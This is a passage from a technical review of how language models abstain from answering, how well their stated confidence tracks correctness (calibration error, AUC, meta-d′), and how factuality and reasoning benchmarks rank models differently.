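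| Model | Score at λ = 0, plain → cautious | Score at λ = 1, plain → cautious | Tie at λ ≈ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.3 |

All four cautious versions scored lower than the plain versions on accuracy alone (λ = 0) and higher when each wrong answer deducted a point (λ = 1). The ranking of different models also changed. The plain version of Grok 4 beat the plain version of Claude Opus 4.5 by 12 points at λ = 0 but trailed it by 5 at λ = 1. The 5-point gap is about 2.6 standard errors if the errors are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment used default settings and was not designed to compare developers.

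The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. Telling Grok 4 that abstaining would earn half a point, equivalent to a penalty of 1, raised its plain score at λ = 1 from 0.02 to 0.22. GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18. An extra instruction can't teach a model thousands of obscure facts, so most of the gain must come from better decisions about when to answer. The models abstained more as the stated stakes rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four plain versions still scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

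### Sensitivity and threshold in real models

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,000 multiple-choice questions made from SimpleQA, with and without the option to abstain. When it had to choose one of four answers, it got 63.7% right. When it had a fifth option to abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Its accuracy across all questions fell by more than half, although its knowledge was the same.

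GPT-4o's withheld answers would have been right nearly as often as the ones it gave. It was right on 69% of the questions it answered. If its best guesses stayed the same between the two tests, which was true in roughly four cases out of five, about 60% of the withheld guesses would also have been right. By the formula above, its decisions to answer or abstain had a d′ of only about 0.26.

GPT-4o's output probabilities were a much better signal, separating its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.90, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8. If confidence is normally distributed, as the simple theory assumes, withholding the least confident 56.6% of guesses would have made about 94% of the remaining answers right. But GPT-4o did not apply a strict threshold. Its chance of abstaining was about 50% at a confidence of 77% and still about a quarter when confidence was close to 100%.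 The prompt also included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. Good confidence estimates therefore don't guarantee good abstention, and a test that records only behaviour can underestimate how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention by altering the internal activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B, as it answered. They pushed the activations towards the pattern typical of either high-confidence or low-confidence answers. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed only from 59.2% to 53.7%. They estimated that 67% of the effect on abstention came from changes in confidence and 26% from changes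 in the rule that links confidence to abstention. A model that starts to abstain less may therefore have become more confident without lowering the confidence it requires to answer.

Abstention rates also depend on the prompt. An instruction about confidence thresholds that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma. The researchers tried 20 rewordings. When the instruction was to answer only if more than 100% confident, which is impossible, only 13 of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions.

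*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) estimated sensitivity and threshold separately for three small models, using the average log-probability of the words in each answer to measure confidence. The fitted sensitivity, a version of d′ that allows unequal spreads, was 1.97 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1.39 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Mistral also had the lower threshold. Cacioli concludes that Mistral discriminates better and needs a different threshold rather than more capability.

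That conclusion is shaky, because the AUC ranks the models in the opposite order, with 0.71 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama. A fitted sensitivity of 1.97 would imply an AUC of about 0.92. Mistral's estimate also fell to between 1.45 and 1.59 when Cacioli grouped the confidence values differently. The theory separates sensitivity from the threshold, but estimates of both can depend heavily on the method.

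It is also hard to change a model's threshold without changing its sensitivity. Instruction tuning lowered Llama's threshold and barely changed its fitted sensitivity (from 1.45 to 1.39), but its AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.77. A prompt asking for caution made the two tuned models abstain on 8–11% of questions and reduced their sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Calibration and meta-d′ help compare the confidence of models that differ in accuracy.

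### Omitted answers in psychometrics

Examiners face the same problem when students skip questions. One approach is an item response tree, which treats a response as a series of yes-or-no steps. For abstention, the tree needs two equations:

P(attempt) = σ(a₁(φ − b₁)),

P(right, if attempted) = σ(a₂(θ − b₂)).

The trait φ is a model's willingness to answer, and θ is its ability to answer correctly. Attempting an answer and getting it right each have their own difficulty and discrimination. A model answers correctly with probability P(attempt) × P(right, if attempted) and withholds an answer with probability 1 − P(attempt).

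The second equation applies only to attempted questions. Tutz (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, stresses that the parameters of a later step are conditional, describing only responses that passed the earlier steps. This matters when models attempt different questions. With every discrimination set to 1 and every difficulty to 0, model B's 82% accuracy on attempted questions gives it a θ of 1.50, while model A's 60% gives it 0.41. If both models would get 60 right when forced to answer every question, the difference in θ comes entirely from B's choice of questions.

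Simpler methods do no better. B's true accuracy under this assumption is 60%, but ignoring the withheld answers gives 82%, and counting them as wrong gives 45%. Bacci and Bartolucci (2018), in *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses*, warn that both methods bias the estimates and make comparisons between people unfair.

They instead treat the tendency to respond as a latent variable of its own, an idea they trace to the psychometrician Frederic Lord in 1983. Their data come from a 36-question entrance test at an Italian university's economics faculty in 2011, covering logic, mathematics and verbal comprehension. If U is the ability that a question measures and V is the tendency to respond, then

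P(right) = σ(αU − β),

P(respond) = σ(γ₁U + γ₂V − δ).

The parameters β and δ act as difficulties. Ability affects both equations, since better students may be more confident and so skip fewer questions. V affects only whether a student responds. Bacci and Bartolucci describe it as the opposite of risk aversion when wrong answers carry a penalty. They assume that U and V are independent given background characteristics, and γ₁ captures any link between ability and responding. Their model therefore isn't evidence that ability and willingness to answer are unrelated.

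Its assumption that, among students with the same U and V, responding to a question does not depend on whether the answer would have been right also fits language models poorly. This assumption rules out sensitivity to individual questions beyond what their general difficulty explains. In the GPT-4o experiment, confidence on a question predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty did, and also predicted whether the answer was right.

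Guo and Xu (2019), in *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items*, allow for this dependence. Leaving out a term for questions that students never reach, the logistic version of their equation is

P(withheld) = σ(g − τ + ζ + γY).

Here g is a baseline, τ is the test-taker's tendency to respond, and ζ is higher for questions people often skip. Y is 1 if the answer would have been right and 0 if wrong. A negative γ means test-takers are more likely to withhold wrong answers than right ones, so γ plays much the same role as sensitivity. If B withholds 25% of its right guesses and 75% of its wrong ones, its γ is about −2.2.

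Guo and Xu use the same γ for every test-taker, but a comparison of language models would need a separate γ for each model. It would also need to estimate how ability correlates with the tendency to respond, because according to Guo and Xu, that correlation is why an analyst cannot ignore missing answers.

When a student skips a question, testers don't know whether the student would have answered it correctly. With a language model, they can ask the question again in a new conversation and require an answer. Doing this for many models, and repeating the test at several stated penalties for wrong answers, would give each model separate estimates of knowledge, sensitivity and threshold. Whether these are three separate traits would still depend on how they correlate across models. If the models with the most knowledge also had the highest sensitivity, one trait might describe both.

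### Abstention as a propensity

With a fixed penalty and the right threshold, a model can only benefit from more knowledge or sensitivity. Raising the threshold helps only up to a point. In the single-model table, the score at λ = 1 rises from 20 to 36 and then falls to 29 as the threshold increases.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a way to measure traits of this kind. They call them propensities, meaning systematic tendencies in behaviour, and distinguish them from capabilities, for which more is always better. Each question has a band of suitable levels, from b_l to b_u, and the chance of success falls on either side:

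P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ)).

The factor A makes the curve peak at 1 in the middle of the band, and the full version also makes the sides steeper when the band is narrow. If the band has no upper limit, the formula becomes the two-parameter IRT formula.

One study examined four propensities, including ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer about things one does not know, with prudence at the other end of the scale. The researchers used easy questions so that models would rarely fail for lack of capability. They also gave each of 12 models seven system prompts asking for levels from −3 to +3. The correlation between requested and measured levels was at least 0.89 for 11 models, and 0.72 for o1 because one estimate failed. Without such a prompt, the models' levels ranged from −0.71 to 0.64, a small part of the range that the prompts asked for. These results suggest that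 willingness to answer is partly a setting that users can change.

An ideal band of willingness to answer suits a model's average score over many questions, but it suits a single right-or-wrong question less well. More willingness can only help when the model's best guess is right, and can only hurt when the guess is wrong or the question has no answer. A peak at intermediate willingness appears only when an analyst averages over both kinds of question. Whether willingness helps on a given question also depends on what the particular model knows, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have another language model set each band from the question alone.

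A band between too bold and too cautious makes more sense when answers can be partly specific. Suppose a model can reliably place an event in autumn but can't give the exact date. Naming a date would be too bold and probably wrong, while giving no answer would be too cautious. The best response is "in autumn".

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up set of test questions, does not yet cover such cases. It provides questions for 28 propensities, including ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge), but the suitable range for every generated question extends to one end of the scale. This was a design choice, since each question separates only two neighbouring levels. A second language model, which judged the ranges without seeing the intended ones, matched both limits exactly on 30.5% of the questions and placed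 both within one level on 83.2%.

The evidence that propensities improve prediction is modest. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the accompanying text, and predicted which ones each model would get right. Adding each question's ratings for ultracrepidarianism (answering beyond one's knowledge) to 18 ratings of the capabilities it required raised the average AUC by just under 0.02, for example from 0.673 to 0.689 for models prompted to be neutral. On six ordinary benchmarks, ratings for three propensities together added 0.019 when predicting results on a benchmark left out of the fitting (p = 0.007), and almost nothing otherwise. Because these ratings describe the questions, the gain shows that questions differ in how much caution they require, not that caution is a separate trait on which models differ.

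Hill-shaped curves also weaken the argument from rank reversals, which holds only if the chance of success always rises with the trait. Suppose three models have willingness levels of −2, 0 and 1, and scores peak at level 0 on one benchmark and at level 1 on another. The models at 0 and 1 swap places between the benchmarks, while the model at −2 comes last on both. A single trait has then made the rankings partly disagree, which analysts would normally take as a sign of a second trait. They can avoid this ambiguity by estimating each model's threshold directly and counting traits from those estimates instead of from success scores.

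## Comparing confidence when models differ in accuracy

A model can abstain well only if its confidence reflects how likely its answers are to be right. Researchers usually score that confidence with one of two formulas, both of which also depend on the model's accuracy.

Suppose a model gives N answers. For each answer i, cᵢ is its confidence, between 0 and 1, and zᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

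ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in the bin. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)².

Lower is better for both. Now take two models that report a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, one with an accuracy of 80% and the other with 50%. Their calibration errors are 0.1 and 0.4. Their Brier scores are

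0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17 and 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41.

The more accurate model scores better on both measures, even though the two models report identical confidence and neither model's confidence helps identify its wrong answers.

Higher accuracy lowers calibration error only because the models are overconfident. If a model with 80% accuracy and one with 50% accuracy both always reported 0.5, their calibration errors would be 0.3 and 0. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that state their confidence in words or numbers are mostly overconfident, so in practice calibration error tends to favour accurate models. The Brier score favours them even when calibration is perfect. A model that always reports its true accuracy *a* gets a score of *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.16 at 80% and 0.25 at 50%.

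The scores are still correct, because a reported confidence of 0.9 is closer to the truth for the model that is right 80% of the time. But it is a mistake to read that model's better score as evidence of a separate ability to judge its own answers.

### Three controls for accuracy

In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often accounting for accuracy changes which model in a pair is better calibrated, using eight pairs of open models. Three pairs compared a small model with a large one: Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). The other five compared a model with itself at two levels of reasoning: three sizes of Qwen3 with "thinking" on or off, and both sizes of GPT-OSS at high or low effort.

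Each pair took five tests. FreshQA and TriviaQA test factual knowledge, while GPQA Diamond, LiveBench's reasoning section and the science and computing parts of MMLU-Pro mainly test reasoning. The researchers measured confidence in three ways: by asking the model for a number from 0 to 100, by reading off the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true, and by having it answer ten times and counting how many answers matched the first. Eight pairs, five tests and three methods make 120 cases.

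They then applied three controls:

- Same outcomes. Only questions that both models got right or both got wrong count. This kept a median of 78% of the questions.
- Reweighted outcomes. All questions count, but the stronger model's right answers count for less and its wrong ones for more, until its weighted accuracy equals the weaker model's. To go from 80% to 50%, each right answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each wrong one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.
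- Shared candidate answers. Both models rate the same pool of answers, which contains one from each of them.

Without controls, larger leads in accuracy tended to come with larger leads in calibration. Across the 40 combinations of model pair and test, the gap in accuracy and the gap in calibration error correlated at −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). Many of the calibration leads reversed under the controls. Reversal rates reached 53% in some settings (8 of 15 combinations) for small against large models, and 65% for thinking against non-thinking models. The model with the lower calibration error kept its lead under all three controls in only 28.3% of the 120 cases.

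Those maximum rates come from small groups of cases. Yang and colleagues made 720 comparisons across both scores and all three controls, and 265 of them (37%) reversed. When they resampled the questions to allow for sampling noise, 122 of the reversals (17% of all comparisons) appeared in at least 95% of resamples. Reversals were much rarer when the two models' accuracies were within 10 percentage points of each other.

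### Which control answers the user's question?

The controls often disagree. Here are the two Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA, with confidence stated as a number and calibration error in percentage points:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.4% | 71.7% | |
| Error, no control | 32.8 | 20.6 | 72B |
| Error, same outcomes | 27.0 | 27.6 | 7B, barely |
| Error, reweighted outcomes | 32.8 | 40.0 | 7B |
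| Error, shared candidates | 28.4 | 18.6 | 72B |

Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default, partly because it keeps every question and partly because in 79.2% of cases it agreed with the same-outcomes control about whether the ranking reversed. But reweighting is seriously flawed because it makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. A model that is right 71.7% of the time and always reports 71.7% confidence has no calibration error. After the reweighting in the table, its accuracy would count as 41.4% and its calibration error would be 30.3 points. The 72B model's 40.0 is therefore a poor measure of its calibration.

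Reweighting can even reverse a correct ranking. Suppose a strong model always reports 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, while a weak one always reports 0.6 and is right 50% of the time. Their raw calibration errors are 0 and 0.1. Reweighting both to 50% accuracy changes the errors to 0.3 and 0.1, so the weak model looks better calibrated. If the strong model also correctly answers every question the weak one does, the same-outcomes control leaves a set of questions on which both are 71% accurate. The errors are then about 0.09 and 0.11, so the strong model stays ahead. For some of the reversals in the study, the raw ranking could be right and the controlled one wrong.

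The underlying disagreement is over what to hold fixed. In their mathematical argument, Yang and colleagues treat two models as behaving identically if they are equally confident when right and equally confident when wrong. But higher confidence is generally justified for a more accurate model, including on the questions it gets wrong. Users also don't know whether an answer is right when they read it, so they cannot control for correctness.

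Someone who wants to take a model's stated 90% confidence at face value should therefore look at its raw calibration error on questions like their own. If the model will grade other models' answers, testing it on shared candidate answers most closely matches that use. The other two controls can indicate that a calibration lead may come from accuracy, but they can't confirm this on their own.

Many users, however, can check only some of a model's answers and want to know which ones to check. Calibration error doesn't help them much. The model that always reports 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. These users need a model with high sensitivity.

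### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

The usual measure of sensitivity is the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence. A model that always reports the same confidence has an AUC of 0.5. A model that reports 100% whenever it is right and 99% whenever it is wrong has an AUC of 1, even if it is badly calibrated.

The AUC also depends on accuracy, for a less obvious reason. Suppose a model has to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative, and suppose its evidence is a single number, normally distributed with a higher mean for positive sentences. The model answers "positive" when the evidence is above some cutoff. Its ability at the task is a d′ like the one for abstention, but between two kinds of sentence instead of right and wrong guesses:

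d′ = z(share of positive sentences called positive) − z(share of negative sentences called positive).

With shares of 84% and 16%, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. Evidence far from the cutoff justifies high confidence, and the larger d′ is, the more often a right answer comes with such evidence. Even an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence, is therefore limited by its ability at the task:

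| d′ | Accuracy | AUC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

These figures assume a cutoff halfway between the two means. An AUC of 0.70 would be well short of ideal for a model with 93% accuracy but better than should be possible for one with 69%.

Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the model actually gave. Dividing it by the real d′ gives the M-ratio:

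M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′.

An M-ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the information available from the task. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) estimated these quantities for three models on three two-choice tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative (20,000 sentences), whether it came from speech or writing (10,000), and whether a "the" had been deleted from it (10,000). They rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

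| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral Medium | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral Medium | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
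| | Mistral Medium | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Across the nine rows, AUC followed d′ closely, with a rank correlation of 0.9. GPT-5's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 between the first two tasks, while its M-ratio barely changed. DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUC than Mistral on the second, but a lower M-ratio.

The first task gives the best evidence about whether the traits are separate. All three models were about equally good at it, yet their M-ratios ranged from 0.69 to 0.90, and the task included too many sentences for chance to explain DeepSeek's deficit. On the second task, DeepSeek had the highest d′ and the lowest M-ratio. Ability at a task therefore doesn't determine how well a model judges its own answers. But three models are far too few to estimate how the two correlate in general, and Servajean and Servajean note recent evidence that the M-ratio is not fully independent of d′.

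### Open questions and a faulty grader

Most factual questions don't offer two choices, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) calls meta-d′ inapplicable to open-ended questions. Researchers can still compute it by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two choices, but then d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of outcomes and confidence, so their ratio is close to 1 regardless of the model.

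*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) shows that the ratio can be unstable when used this way. The study ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 open questions in two number formats, one of which stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory. For questions on arts and literature, the M-ratio rose from 0.61, the lowest of four fields, to 1.54, the highest. The fields ranked in the same order by AUC in both formats.

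Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, drops the M-ratio for open questions and uses a measure from information theory instead:

information ratio = (information that confidence gives about correctness) / (uncertainty about correctness without it).

It is 0 if confidence is useless and 1 if it reveals exactly which answers are right. The study covers 224,000 answers from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and takes confidence from the average log-probability of the words in each answer. On TriviaQA the results were:

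| Model | Accuracy | Information ratio | Accuracy on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 82.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 80.1% |

The fourth model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had an accuracy of 56.0% and a ratio of 0.206. The highest ratio is 1.98 times the lowest. Gemma is the most accurate of the four, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct becomes more accurate than Gemma if a user keeps only the most confident half of the answers.

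In earlier versions of the study, ranking the models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. That result came largely from the automatic grader, which often marked a right answer wrong if it appeared inside a longer sentence. It rejected 53% of one model's right answers. After correction, the rank correlation between accuracy and the information ratio was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on a second set of questions. With only four models, neither correlation is strong evidence either way, but the correction shows that grading errors that differ between models can create an apparent trade-off between accuracy and informative confidence.

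Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, gave somewhat better evidence that accuracy and the information ratio can vary separately. As temperature rose from 0.3 to 1, accuracy tended to fall in all four models, while the information ratio stayed nearly flat in three of them. But this evidence concerns changes within a model, not differences between models.

### Variation between fields of knowledge

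A model's confidence may be informative about one subject and nearly useless about another. In Cacioli's corrected results, all four models had their lowest information ratio in science and technology, out of six fields. Gemma's ratio was 0.079 in that field and 0.275 in popular culture. Llama-3-8B-Base's ratio varied much less, from 0.256 to 0.331.

In a larger study, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) looked for such patterns in 33 recent models. He gave each model up to 1,500 MMLU questions in six groups and asked it to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average AUC was highest for applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine (0.75) and lowest for natural science and formal reasoning (both 0.66).

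Differences between individual models' profiles were less reliable. When Cacioli split the questions at random into two halves, a model's profile across the six groups on one half correlated at only about 0.16 with its profile on the other. Strong models make too few mistakes for their profiles to be measured reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.89 on applied subjects and 0.49 on natural science, but it gave only seven wrong answers in natural science, so the gap may not reflect a real weakness. The evidence so far supports a general warning about scientific and formal questions, but not choosing a model for its profile.

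### Is self-knowledge a separate trait?

The *Atlas* has enough models for a rough answer. A model's overall AUC was fairly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.87 across models between scores on the two halves of the questions. The published scores and error counts give a rank correlation of about 0.77 between AUC and accuracy, with a 95% interval of very roughly 0.6 to 0.9. More accurate models usually have more informative confidence, as one would expect from the ideal observer, but about one pair of models in five changes order between the two measures. Among the 18 models with accuracy above 90%, the correlation is only about 0.4, partly because their accuracies span a narrow range and partly because the AUC is noisier when there are few errors.

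Some models with similar accuracy differ in AUC by much more than noise. GPT-5.4 got 89.5% of the questions right and GPT-oss-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, got 88.1%, but their AUCs were 0.65 and 0.79, a gap of about five standard errors. This gap and the unequal M-ratios of equally able models are fairly strong evidence that accuracy alone does not determine how well a model's confidence tracks its mistakes.

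A higher AUC still doesn't necessarily mean better self-knowledge. The AUC rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B, mostly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got wrong with high confidence. On the ones it still got wrong, its confidence was barely lower than the older model's. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's high-confidence errors, but it was about 8 points less confident on the questions it still got wrong.

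The case that self-knowledge is *one* trait is much weaker, because models rank differently depending on how researchers ask about confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, had 20 models answer questions and then choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. The models whose choices best separated right answers from wrong ones did not tend to have higher AUCs in the *Atlas* (rank correlation 0.00). DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers, yet its stated confidence on MMLU was quite informative (AUC 0.77). Three Gemma 3 models showed the reverse pattern. With 20 models, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.4, and the questions differed as well as the format, but a single strong trait should have produced more agreement.

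A model's stated confidence may partly measure its willingness to commit to an answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked four models for an answer and a confidence rating, and later let them either commit to the answer or abstain. Ratings on a labelled scale predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with a median difference in AUC of 0.13. The models' output probabilities did not consistently predict one better than the other. After Kumaran removed what the ratings shared with those probabilities, the ratings still predicted commitment but were hardly better than chance at predicting correctness. A test that relies on stated confidence could therefore favour models that are more willing to stand by their answers, as well as models that are better at distinguishing their right answers from their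 wrong ones.

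## Factuality, abstention and reasoning measured across the same models

Several benchmarks score the same models on two or more of factuality, abstention and reasoning. The leading model usually changes from one score to another, but this is partly because of how testers define the scores.

### Three leaders on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 questions. It gave the models no search tools and told them to answer only if they were confident. Besides accuracy and the hallucination rate, *AA-Omniscience* reports an index, now called the Net Score, which is 100 × (c − i) / n for c right and i wrong answers to n questions. Only three of the 36 models at launch scored above zero on the index, so a model that withheld every answer would have come fourth. The published figures for four of the models imply these results:

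| Model | Right | Wrong | Index | Hallucination rate | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 5 | 49% | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 0 | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | −6 | 26% | 42% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest index because it gave fewer wrong answers. Claude Haiku 4.5's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, yet when the two models did answer, they were about equally likely to be right. Haiku declined to answer far more questions but also had much lower accuracy, so a low hallucination rate does not imply high factuality.

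Scores have risen a great deal since then, but a different model still leads on each of the three measures. The first row below comes from the September 2026 *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard and the second from the version that Artificial Analysis released in October.

| Version | Highest index | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
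| October 2026 (v1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

The rows are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The October figures imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Among the October leaders, Fable 5.1 comes first if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.5, Carbon if it is between about 0.5 and 4, and Argon if it is higher. Differences in the models' confidence thresholds alone could produce this pattern.

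The launch paper also compared AA-Omniscience with the company's Intelligence Index, which then combined the same ten benchmarks on which Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index and badly on AA-Omniscience, and Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse. These reversals are suggestive, but they are selected examples, and the paper gives no correlation for all 36 models. Recent comparisons are harder to interpret because the Intelligence Index now includes AA-Omniscience, so some of any agreement between them comes from that overlap.

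### A different set of questions for each model

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly. In October, these made up 32% of the questions for Fable 5.1 and 52% for Argon. The questions Fable 5.1 missed were probably harder on average than those Argon missed, since Fable 5.1 got more of the easier ones right.

This can make two models look different when they behave the same way. Suppose a test has 60 moderately hard questions and 40 very hard ones. A strong model gets only the 60 moderately hard questions right, while a weak model misses all 100. Both give wrong answers to 20 of the very hard questions, and the weak model also gives wrong answers to 6 of the moderately hard ones. The strong model's hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%, and the weak model's is 26/100, or 26%, even though they made the same number of errors on the 40 questions both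 missed.

A model also lowers its rate when it declines a question it would have answered correctly, because this adds a question to the denominator without adding an error. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, may therefore have a rate of 1% because it has little factual knowledge and declines nearly every question. The next-lowest rate in September was 12%. A fairer comparison of two models would cover only the questions that both get wrong when they have to answer.

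### Knowledge and reasoning in 201 models

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 201 models from 27 developers up to 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. For the three most obscure levels, Li calculated the share of wrong answers among all wrong and withheld answers. This share varied widely between developers. It was 89–97% for Google's smaller Gemma models and averaged 11% for Anthropic's Claude models. It was 98–99% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, but 3–4% for the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.

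The changing denominator could hardly explain gaps this large, and differences in knowledge don't explain them either. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar accuracy, 77% and 75%, although their developers were at opposite ends of the range when Li tested those generations. A developer can apparently change how often its models guess much faster than it can change what they know.

Abstention can also lower a model's score on questions it could have answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%. At the fifth level of obscurity, Sonnet 4 abstained on 85% of questions and 3.7 Sonnet on only 15%. Li attributes most of the lower score to what he calls refusal policy. That is plausible, but only a test that required Sonnet 4 to answer could confirm that it could still answer correctly.

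For reasoning, Li compared how scores changed over time among models of the same size. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, scores published by developers rose by about 2 percentage points a month. Accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month on Li's own questions, with a 95% interval that included zero, and by 0.03 points a month on SimpleQA. The changes that improved GPQA scores did little for factual recall. Some of the GPQA gain could come from training on similar questions, but that still would not be a gain in general factual knowledge.

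Turning on a model's "thinking" mode gave a similar result. In 30 comparisons, each of the same model with and without it, factual accuracy rose by only 2.3 points on average and fell in several cases. The benefit was largest for questions of medium obscurity and disappeared for the most obscure ones. Li concludes that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but doesn't supply facts it lacks.

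Knowledge and reasoning are still far from unrelated across models, since both improve with size. In the sample of 30 models with published GPQA scores, the logarithm of a model's size accounted for 52% of the variance in GPQA and 90% of the variance in Li's test. If size were the only link, the two scores would correlate at

√(0.52 × 0.90) ≈ 0.68,

and about a quarter of all pairs of models would change order between them. Two models of very different sizes will therefore usually rank the same way on both tests, while a new small model may beat an old one on reasoning and still know no more.

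Li's data cannot show whether factual knowledge is one trait. He ran six models of increasing strength on the questions to sort them by obscurity, then dropped the roughly 15% that a stronger model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This removes ambiguous questions, but also evidence that models differ in which facts they get right, not just in how many.

### Abstention on questions without an answer

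*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 datasets, that nobody could answer as asked. Some have false premises, and others leave out something essential, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision and found that the models seldom abstained without reason.

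Average recall hardly changed with size across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, in sharp contrast to Li's results for factual knowledge. None of the 20 models, all of them now old, did best on every dataset.

More accurate models abstained more often on school mathematics problems with key information removed, but less often on FreshQA, where the correct answer had changed since the models' training. Perhaps a model that has learned the old answer well is more likely to give it than to abstain.

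A single trait could still produce this result, but by the sign rule for three correlations, only if the two abstention scores correlate negatively with each other. If models that abstain more in mathematics also abstain more on out-of-date facts, a single trait cannot explain the result. With at most 20 models, all three correlations would be imprecise.

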